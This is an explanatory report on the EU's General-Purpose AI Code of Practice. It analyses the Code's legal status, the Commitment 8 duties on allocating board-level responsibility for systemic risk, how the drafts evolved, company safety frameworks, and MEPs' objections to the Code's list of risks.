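# The European Parliament and the AI Office on governance duties in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

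## What is the Code, and what does a company gain by following it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that AI developers can follow to show that they meet the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A GPAI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The rules are in Chapter V of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. They apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervises providers through its AI Office.

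The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern every provider. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". In Commitment 8 of that chapter, providers promise to decide who in the company is responsible for that risk, up to board level. How much that promise matters depends on the Code's legal status, which commentators have often described wrongly.

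### The legal duties behind the Code

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the many products other firms build on one model.

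Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can adjust the criteria as the technology changes, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it must also publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. Providers must notify the Commission of such models, but they can contest the presumption. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), a provider may send arguments with its notification that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing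 systemic risk.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
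- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Article 55's duties bind the company as a whole. The article does not mention boards, executives or how they divide responsibility. Commitment 8 of the Code supplies that detail, so a company's duty to name responsible people comes from the Code and only indirectly from the Act.

The other commitments in the Safety and Security chapter set out procedures for carrying out the four duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that signs commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. Before releasing a model, it must use criteria it set in advance to decide whether the risks are acceptable,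 and send the AI Office a report on the model. If the risks are unacceptable, it must take corrective action, such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

### Who wrote the Code and who approved it

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academics may support the process. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, aim to ensure that a code covers at least the obligations in Article 53 (for all GPAI providers) and Article 55. They then assess the finished text and monitor how well it works. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so official documents often use the two names interchangeably.

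The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants joined the process after its launch in July 2024, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

Article 56 gives the European Parliament no role. Parliament adopted the Act jointly with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and on 16 June 2026 it voted on a law that amended Article 56, in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). But members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had no vote on any draft of the Code, on the final text or on the finding that the text was adequate. When some MEPs called for a weak Code to be rejected, they were asking others to reject it, because Parliament has no power to do so. Parliament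 has more say over the computing threshold, which the Commission can change only by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that either Parliament or the Council can block within three months.

The experts finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The dates of the drafts below come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The dates from August 2025 onwards come from the Commission.

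| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission finds the Code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's GPAI obligations start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers start |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

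For a year, providers had legal obligations that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office's powers of investigation and enforcement then began on schedule. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems. Some readers mistook this for a general delay, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members against that reading.

### What a Signatory gains

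The European Commission holds that the Code adds nothing to the law and is a voluntary tool that helps providers demonstrate compliance with duties they already have. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release that accompanied the final text, the Commission promised Signatories (the developers that sign) "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways.

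The advantage of signing is that the European Commission concentrates on checking whether the company keeps to the Code. According to the Commission's questions and answers on signing, a provider that does not sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. The Code therefore serves partly as a standard even for companies that reject it, and a provider that disliked Commitment 8 would probably still have to tell the AI Office what it does instead.

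Signatories could also expect more lenient treatment in the first year. The Commission's general questions and answers stated that if Signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not consider them to have broken their commitments or reproach them for violating the Act. The answers on signing are more cautious, stating that the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat incomplete implementation as a breach. The general answers offered this leniency for the year that began on 2 August 2025, so companies can no longer count on it.

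Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny fits the Commission's own description fairly well, but neither set of answers lists smaller fines as a benefit.

To sign the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form. The company may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, Signatories decide again whether to sign the new version.

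### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (1 August 2025) reported 26 initial Signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an undated page that the Commission updates as it confirms signatures, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Almawave and Pleias. These totals overstate how many companies the governance duty covers, because the Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number" of providers, and a company can sign the whole Code without being one of them.

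Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 31 July 2025). It has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, but it has accepted Commitment 8 on the same terms as the full Signatories. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

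### What the adequacy assessment decided

The Commission issued its formal opinion, C(2025) 5361, the day before the obligations began to apply. The test under Article 56 was whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so the Commission assessed the Code's text. It had no conduct to judge, because no company had yet had time to put the Code into practice.

The Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" those obligations, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The main reservation was that the Code has no key performance indicators, which Article 56 asks for "as appropriate". The Commission accepted the reporting commitments as sufficient for now. Werner (2025), in *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool*, a post for the AI-auditing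 firm BABL AI, adds that the Commission encouraged exploring performance metrics and wider reporting in future versions.

Neither summary mentions a finding on Commitment 8, and both refer to governance only in passing, in lists with cybersecurity and other safeguards. They therefore give little support for citing the opinion as a considered endorsement of the board-level duty. The missing indicators also matter more for governance than for incident reporting, because an outsider can check whether a company met the Code's reporting deadlines, but it is much harder to judge the quality of a board's oversight from documents.

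The AI Board was due to issue its own assessment, which the Commission described in its opinion as a separate step, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to the Commission's page on the Code, both bodies have confirmed that the Code is adequate, but the page doesn't give the Board's reasons. The Commission can reassess the Code later.

Besides finding a code adequate, the Commission could originally approve it under Article 56 by an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. This would give the code "general validity" in the EU. *Recital 117* of the EU AI Act describes the same option. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code had general validity "through its endorsement", but an opinion on adequacy is not an implementing act. There is no sign that the Commission ever adopted such an act, and it no longer can, because the European Union's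 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, deleted the power. The new wording also makes the Commission the sole assessor of future codes, though it must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The Commission can still impose common rules by implementing act if a code turns out to be inadequate.

### Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

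EU product law commonly uses a presumption of conformity. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Some descriptions of the Code give it much the same effect. For example, the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding requirements.

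The wording of Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act is enough to show that following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The next sentence attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards alone. The legislators could have used the same phrase for codes but did not. The Code also states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

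Parliament and the Council have since explained, in recital 41 of the European Union's amending law, that codes need no approval by implementing act because they have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals guide the reading of a law and are not binding as its articles are, but this one is consistent with the article, which leaves little room for reasonable dispute.

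The same recital clears up a smaller puzzle. Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, which might suggest that a code without formal approval is useless. Recital 41 makes clear that providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) for this where Article 55(2) would make sense, apparently a slip.)

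A Signatory can offer its adherence as evidence and expect the AI Office to treat that as its starting point, but the AI Office may still find the evidence insufficient. If a company assigns responsibility for systemic risk as Commitment 8 requires, but then fails to mitigate a serious risk that its own staff had identified, it has kept that commitment and may still have breached Article 55(1). A company that never signed does not break the law by organising its oversight differently, provided it can show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means.

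## What does the Code require of boards and other oversight bodies?

Commitment 8 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) requires a Signatory to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company (Measure 8.1), give those people appropriate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Measure 1.1 also requires the company to describe this division of responsibility in its Safety and Security Framework.

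The idea also appears outside the EU. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the allocation of risk responsibility among the governance practices for general-purpose AI and gives the Code as an example. It also warns that the field is young and that some methods will not suit every developer. The Code allows for differences between developers by combining an open-ended duty with a more detailed model that companies may follow if they want more certainty.

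### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the company's risk processes to work and checking that they do.
- **Assurance:** giving the overseers internal and, where appropriate, external confirmation that those processes are adequate.

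The division resembles the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which an earlier draft of the Code cited. In that model, the managers whose work creates a risk are responsible for managing it, a separate risk team supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. In an AI company, a head of research who decides to train a more capable model would be responsible for managing the resulting risk. A risk officer would monitor how the research department handles it, and an auditor would tell a board committee whether the process works.

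The company must divide these responsibilities among five levels: the supervisory body or an equivalent, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as third-party auditors. The two kinds of assurance provider are required only "if available", so a company without an internal audit department can still satisfy the Measure. The general duty does not assign each responsibility to a particular level, so the company may divide the work to suit its structure and complexity.

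However, it cannot leave out any of the four responsibilities. Measure 8.1 introduces them with "This includes", and the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that can be added to.

### Does the company's board have to do the overseeing?

Measure 8.1 of the Code assigns oversight to "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body", so the overseer does not have to be the board.

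The glossary defines a management body as a corporate organ that national law empowers to run the company and to supervise those who run it. This covers both German companies, which often split the two functions between a management board and a supervisory board, and typical American companies, which have one board whose non-executive directors oversee the executives. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the term comes from established usage, such as Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The drafters wanted the text to fit companies that have no distinct board and executive functions.

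The phrase "another suitable independent body" is looser, and the only examples are "a council or board". The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not define "independent" on its own. A company could therefore put forward an internal safety council, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it was independent enough. A recital in the chapter requires all Measures to be read in light of their objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That is a reason not to accept a council whose members the chief executive can dismiss or overrule at will.

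Even when oversight is moved elsewhere, Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee the allocation of resources. The Code offers no alternative body for this task.

### When a company can presume that it meets Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a Signatory meets four conditions. This presumption applies only within the Code and only to this Measure, unlike the presumption of conformity that the Act reserves for harmonised standards. Three of the conditions have a lighter version for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-caps, the next size category up.

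| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Primarily one member of the supervisory body |
| Ownership | Suitable executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development, and who pass lower-level duties to operational managers | None |
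| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for those activities | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and external assurance as appropriate | The supervisory body itself assesses the processes periodically, for example by approving the company's review of its Framework |

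The Code recognises committees, risk officers and audit functions as one way to meet Measure 8.1. A company without them does not automatically break its commitment, but it must show that its own arrangement is clear and suitable. To be presumed compliant with the Measure, a company must meet all four conditions, although the words "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" leave some room in how it does so. The Code does not specify how the AI Office could rebut this presumption. The natural reading is that the AI Office starts by assuming the company complies and needs a reason to conclude otherwise.

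Suppose Larkfield AI, an invented company with 2,000 employees, has signed the chapter. Its board has a risk committee, its head of research owns the risks that arise in research, and its internal auditors report to the committee. Its chief risk officer, Ms Vos, also runs product development, so she monitors how the company handles risks that she is responsible for creating.

Larkfield fails the condition on support and monitoring, so it loses the presumption for the whole of Measure 8.1, including the parts it met. It may still argue that it meets the general duty, which does not bar one person from holding two roles. Every responsibility has a named holder, and the company might add that a deputy with no product targets carries out the risk assessments and can take concerns straight to the committee. Another recital gives this argument some support, since it favours recognising alternative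 methods that are more efficient and at least as safe.

The AI Office could reply that Ms Vos has launch dates to meet and is checking her own work, which defeats the purpose of monitoring. It would probably be right unless the deputy could, in practice, delay a launch or escalate a dispute. Larkfield's simplest remedy would be to give the monitoring role to another executive, which would restore the presumption.

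The result might differ if Larkfield were an SME. The lighter version for SMEs does not repeat the ban on combining the roles. If the ban still applied, the lighter version would change nothing, because a large company also needs only one executive for the task. As an SME, Larkfield could therefore probably keep Ms Vos in both jobs and still benefit from the presumption.

### Resources, and protection for staff who report risks

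Measure 8.2 covers four kinds of resources: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power is included because teams testing a large model for dangerous abilities have to run it many times, and they compete with research and product teams for the same machines. The resources must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company therefore can't defend a tiny safety team by pointing to its budget alone. But the Code sets no ratio or minimum, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a team is too small.

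Under Measure 8.3, the company must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people with risk responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The Code's seven examples of such a culture include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use.

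Two of the seven concern whistleblowers. The company tells its workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year, and it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models. The person must have learned the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals and a hostile work environment.

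These are only examples of indicators, joined by "and/or", so non-retaliation is not a separate promise under the Code. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and Measure 8.3 leaves that protection intact. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter did not think existing law was enough. In a statement issued with the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, who would be able to communicate anonymously and have the same rights as those who report to national authorities.

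### How the wording changed from draft to draft

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covered board oversight in a few lines. Companies would allocate responsibility and resources at executive level for addressing systemic risk, and at board level "(or equivalent)" for overseeing it, for instance by setting up a risk committee. The drafters asked readers whether these duties should vary with company size.

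The second draft of the Code was the most specific about job titles. It proposed key performance indicators under which larger companies would appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function. Part of the supervisory body, such as an audit or risk committee, would oversee systemic risk, and internal auditors would report directly to it. Smaller companies would name one responsible executive and some members of the supervisory body. The drafters called all these indicators "potential", so even in this draft the chief risk officer was only a proposal.

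The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all key performance indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. Its main text reduced the governance duty to the three promises now in Commitment 8 and left the detailed Measures to a separate document. The Commission noted in its August 2025 opinion that the Code had no performance indicators. The drafters had tried and abandoned several, including those for governance.

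The final text is less strict about the board than the second draft was. An independent body outside the board may now do the oversight, and the chief risk officer is now only an example in an optional presumption. The second draft would also have given overseers access to whatever information they needed, including at least everything the company documented for the AI Office. The drafters removed this useful right. The final text mentions access to information only as one of the resources in Measure 8.2 and sets no minimum, so a committee can meet regularly and still depend on what executives choose to show it.

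The drafters also removed the express duty to report to the board on how the Framework is working. The first draft would have required companies to present an annual assessment to the board or its equivalent, and the second would have required them to report their assessments to the supervisory body. The final text still requires an assessment at least every twelve months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that its Framework is failing, but Measure 1.3 does not require anyone to present it to the board. In a company that follows the presumption, the person responsible for assurance would normally bring the findings to the overseers anyway. The board does not have to approve the Framework itself either, because a Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require.

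Whistleblower protection also became less binding on companies. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities, while the final text makes this one of the examples under Measure 8.3. The example does cover more people, since the earlier commitment was limited to workers.

Some changes made the duty stricter. The second draft only encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and it did not explicitly require the executive who monitors risk to stay out of research and product development. The final text makes risk culture a commitment and makes the executive's separation from that work one of the conditions for the presumption.

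It is hard to trace any of this to industry pressure. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called much of the draft too prescriptive and asked for all Measures and KPIs to be streamlined. It objected to six-monthly assessments of the Framework, an objection the final text partly met, but the paper did not mention the risk officer or the board committee. A later paper in the same register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked for outside assessment of models to be voluntary and did not object to the allocation of responsibility. Large companies usually have audit committees already, which may explain why neither paper objected on this point, but two papers cannot establish what the whole industry thought.

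### The October 2026 study of Commitment 8

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, released by the EU's Publications Office on 28 October 2026, discusses these provisions at greater length for companies that want help with them. The study considers how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

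Its legal analysis uses the standard methods of interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a burden should not exceed what its aim requires, and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. These principles can conflict. In the Larkfield example, proportionality would help a company whose unusual structure works well, while *effet utile* would favour the AI Office, because monitoring has little practical effect when people monitor themselves.

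On the study's reading, Measure 8.1 requires providers to both define and allocate all four responsibilities. The study then compares the three Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommended implementation priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The catalogue entry lists the corporate author as DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. The Code must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the study's reading of Measure 8.1 would carry considerable weight in a dispute if the study were such guidance. But the entry calls it a study and mentions no guidelines or formal decision, and Commission departments also publish research that does not state the Commission's position. A company can treat the checklist as a good indication of what a careful reader at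 the AI Office might look for, but completing it does not create a presumption, which still depends on the four conditions in Measure 8.1.

### What companies' own Frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that few companies had documented such arrangements. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Four of the criteria relate closely to Measure 8.1.

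| Practice | Companies with higher scores | Remaining companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine at 10% or below |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75%, Google DeepMind 10% | Ten at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10% | Seven at 0% |

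The researchers counted three companies with a board-level committee overseeing risk, but they also reported that one of them, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee, so two is the safer figure. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee that could demand reports from executives, and the board could reverse the executives' decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

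Anthropic gave its reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and consulted it on policy changes. Such a body might count as "another suitable independent body", although a right to be informed and consulted is weaker than a power to overrule. The Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, would be harder to count as independent because its members were the company's own officers.

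The Larkfield problem also has real counterparts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions to train and deploy models and also oversaw compliance with the company's safety policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belonged with the people who take risks or with those who challenge them. At Cohere, the chief executive had delegated authority over risk to the chief scientist, whose title suggests responsibility for research. Either company might struggle to show the separation that the presumption requires.

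Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for protecting people who speak up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, but most of the other companies scored 10% or less.

A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 75% on governance, far above the median. The researchers suggest that this gap reflects a failure to adopt mature practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. That weakens any argument that the conditions in Measure 8.1 are experimental or impractical.

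The scores date from December 2025, eight months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and companies may have rewritten their frameworks since. The scores also measure published promises rather than conduct, so a company that scored 0% might already have had an audit committee reviewing AI risk that its framework didn't mention. A Signatory that relies on such a committee to meet Commitment 8 must now include it in its Framework.

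## What did MEPs object to, and did they object to the governance duties?

A small group of MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act or were following how the Commission applied it criticised the Code. They objected mainly to the choice of risks companies had to assess and to how little companies had to publish. They did not object to the duties in Commitment 8 in any known text, although one early request, for independent experts to assess systemic risk, is closely related.

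### Who the critics were

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, took part in almost every episode. He was one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the law. He and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, co-chair the working group that monitors the Act for Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees. Most of the remaining critics had been shadow rapporteurs, who followed the Act for the other political groups.

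Parliament as a whole does not appear to have adopted a position on the Code. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes how MEPs follow the subject and cites the working group and a press release from the co-chairs, but no resolution or vote. The briefing dates from August 2025, so it would not cover any later resolution or vote. Parliament's June 2026 vote on the amending law concerned the status of codes in general, not the merits of this one.

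The critics had informal access to the drafters. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists meetings with representatives of Parliament as part of the drafting process.

### The first complaints in committee

Benifei first reported to the internal market committee on 12 December 2024, about a month after the first draft. He said that some measures needed to be clearer and stronger, according to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, written for the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. He wanted the information that companies must share to be good enough for checking models for bias and compliance with data protection law. The working group also found the method behind the concept of systemic risk unclear.

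The group also asked the Commission to make the second draft require "an assessment of systemic risks and their mitigation by an independent expert". This request is the closest any MEP text comes to addressing governance. Outside checks of this kind fall under assurance in Commitment 8.

The drafters partly adopted this. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the third draft called on companies releasing systemic-risk models to have external experts evaluate those models. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues keeps that duty in Appendix 3.5, with two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, such as one that has already gone through the Code's full assessment. It is also excused if it searched early but failed to appoint anyone qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. In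 that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The evaluators test the model and the safeguards built into it. Appendix 3.5 does not require them to find out who in the company is responsible for a risk, or whether the board sees their results. So even this request, which the drafters largely met, did not affect how responsibility is divided within the company.

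Benifei reported on the second draft on 17 February 2025, according to Agence Europe, or 18 February, according to Parliament's website. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* quotes his "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about whether companies that build on a model could access that information. His reported remarks do not mention the draft's governance proposals, such as the chief risk officer.

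### The letter of March 2025

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, provoked the best-known protest. The first two drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The first also included disinformation, and the second included manipulation that threatens democratic values. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, Fortune, 2025) reported that the third draft moved risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination into a list "for potential consideration". The official summary of changes described them as additional risks that providers "may choose" to assess.

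Eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission Vice-President responsible for technology. Five were sitting MEPs, two were former MEPs, and one had negotiated for the Council.

| Signatory | Political group | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | Socialists and Democrats | MEP, rapporteur |
| Axel Voss | European People's Party (centre-right) | MEP, shadow rapporteur |
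| Svenja Hahn | Renew | MEP, shadow rapporteur |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | MEP, shadow rapporteur |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | MEP, shadow rapporteur |
| Deirdre Clune | European People's Party | Former MEP, shadow rapporteur |
| Petar Vitanov | Socialists and Democrats | Former MEP, shadow rapporteur |
| Carme Artigas | None | Represented the Council presidency during Spain's term |

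They signed as "representatives of the co-legislators", but the letter commits neither Parliament nor the Council. Meyer says they sent it on Tuesday 25 March, while Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), datelined 26 March, says they sent it at the end of the previous week. The agency also counts seven MEPs, which is right only if the two former members are included.

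The signatories first argued that the Act does not let companies treat risks to rights, society and democracy as optional. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health, safety and public security, and a recital adds harm to democratic processes, discrimination and disinformation. The signatories feared, for example, that a provider might "adopt more extreme political positions" or that its model might help foreign powers to interfere in elections.

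This is partly convincing, because the definition does not rank public security above fundamental rights. But the definition also requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, a condition the letter does not discuss. Much weaker models can also produce discriminatory text, so a company could argue that discrimination often fails this condition. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter later took a similar position. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they suggested that the Commission issue enforcement priorities limiting the duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

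Second, the signatories argued that the third draft wrongly merged the test for which models the systemic-risk rules cover with the test for what their providers must assess. A model is covered either because of its capabilities or because the Commission designates it on grounds such as size and reach. Once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, with no further filter for severity. They compared this with the Digital Services Act.

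The argument goes too far, because the capability condition appears in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the rules for designating models, so the drafters had to apply it to risks in some way. But the condition is a poor reason to make a whole class of risks optional, because it has to be applied to each risk separately. For instance, a model's ability to identify people from scattered online posts might grow with its general capabilities and threaten privacy in a way that older models could not.

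The letter's third objection was that a code may not rewrite what the legislators agreed. It cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (case C-355/10) that the legislature must adopt the essential rules on a subject itself rather than delegate them.

The third argument is weak as a point of law, because a voluntary code cannot change a law. Article 55 would have required the same things if the third draft had become final. The draft's preamble also stated that a gap in the Code did not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

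The argument is much stronger as a prediction about supervision. Because the AI Office checks Signatories mainly against the Code, a risk that the Code makes optional would probably get less attention from companies and regulators. In March 2025 the Commission could also still have given the Code general validity through an implementing act, which would have made its omissions more serious. The letter's signatories had a better legal argument in Article 56, under which a code should cover at least the obligations in Article 55. A code that left out some systemic risks would arguably fail that test. They closed by asking Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not reflect the Act's principles, a request that fits this argument better than their case law does.

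### The replies, and a second protest in April

Neither reply promised changes. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that it would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired the drafters' working group on governance, praised the letter's strong wording on the scope of the law and said that the drafters looked forward to engaging with all stakeholders. She was the drafter best placed to discuss board duties, but the letter had not raised them.

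Benifei and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts that Tuesday, and at first he thought there was "space for improvement". He also suspected American pressure, and said it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. The US government had publicly attacked European technology rules, but Meyer's article offers no direct evidence that this influenced the drafters.

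A month later he was still dissatisfied. *AI Act*, an article by Szczepanski (2025) for the French news site Électron Libre, reports that at a committee debate on 28 April he worried that the Commission was making developers' obligations lighter than those in the Act. He called for a substantial revision before publication.

### What the final text requires companies to assess

The final text replaced the optional list with a required process. Under Measure 2.1, a company first lists the potentially systemic risks its model could pose. It must base the list on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match those in the Act's definition and so include risks to fundamental rights. The appendix gives examples that the company must draw on, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes.

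The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides whether it is systemic. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions in the Act's definition, including that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Appendix 1.4 separately names four risks that every Signatory must identify as systemic and assess, whatever this process produces:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
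- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The fourth risk, manipulation, covers part of what the MEPs wanted, since the appendix says it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Discrimination and privacy are not separate risks among the four. A company must consider them, but it may conclude that they fail one of the three conditions and take them no further. It can't skip considering them, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. In doubtful cases it must also read the appendix in good faith, based on how likely and how severe the harm is.

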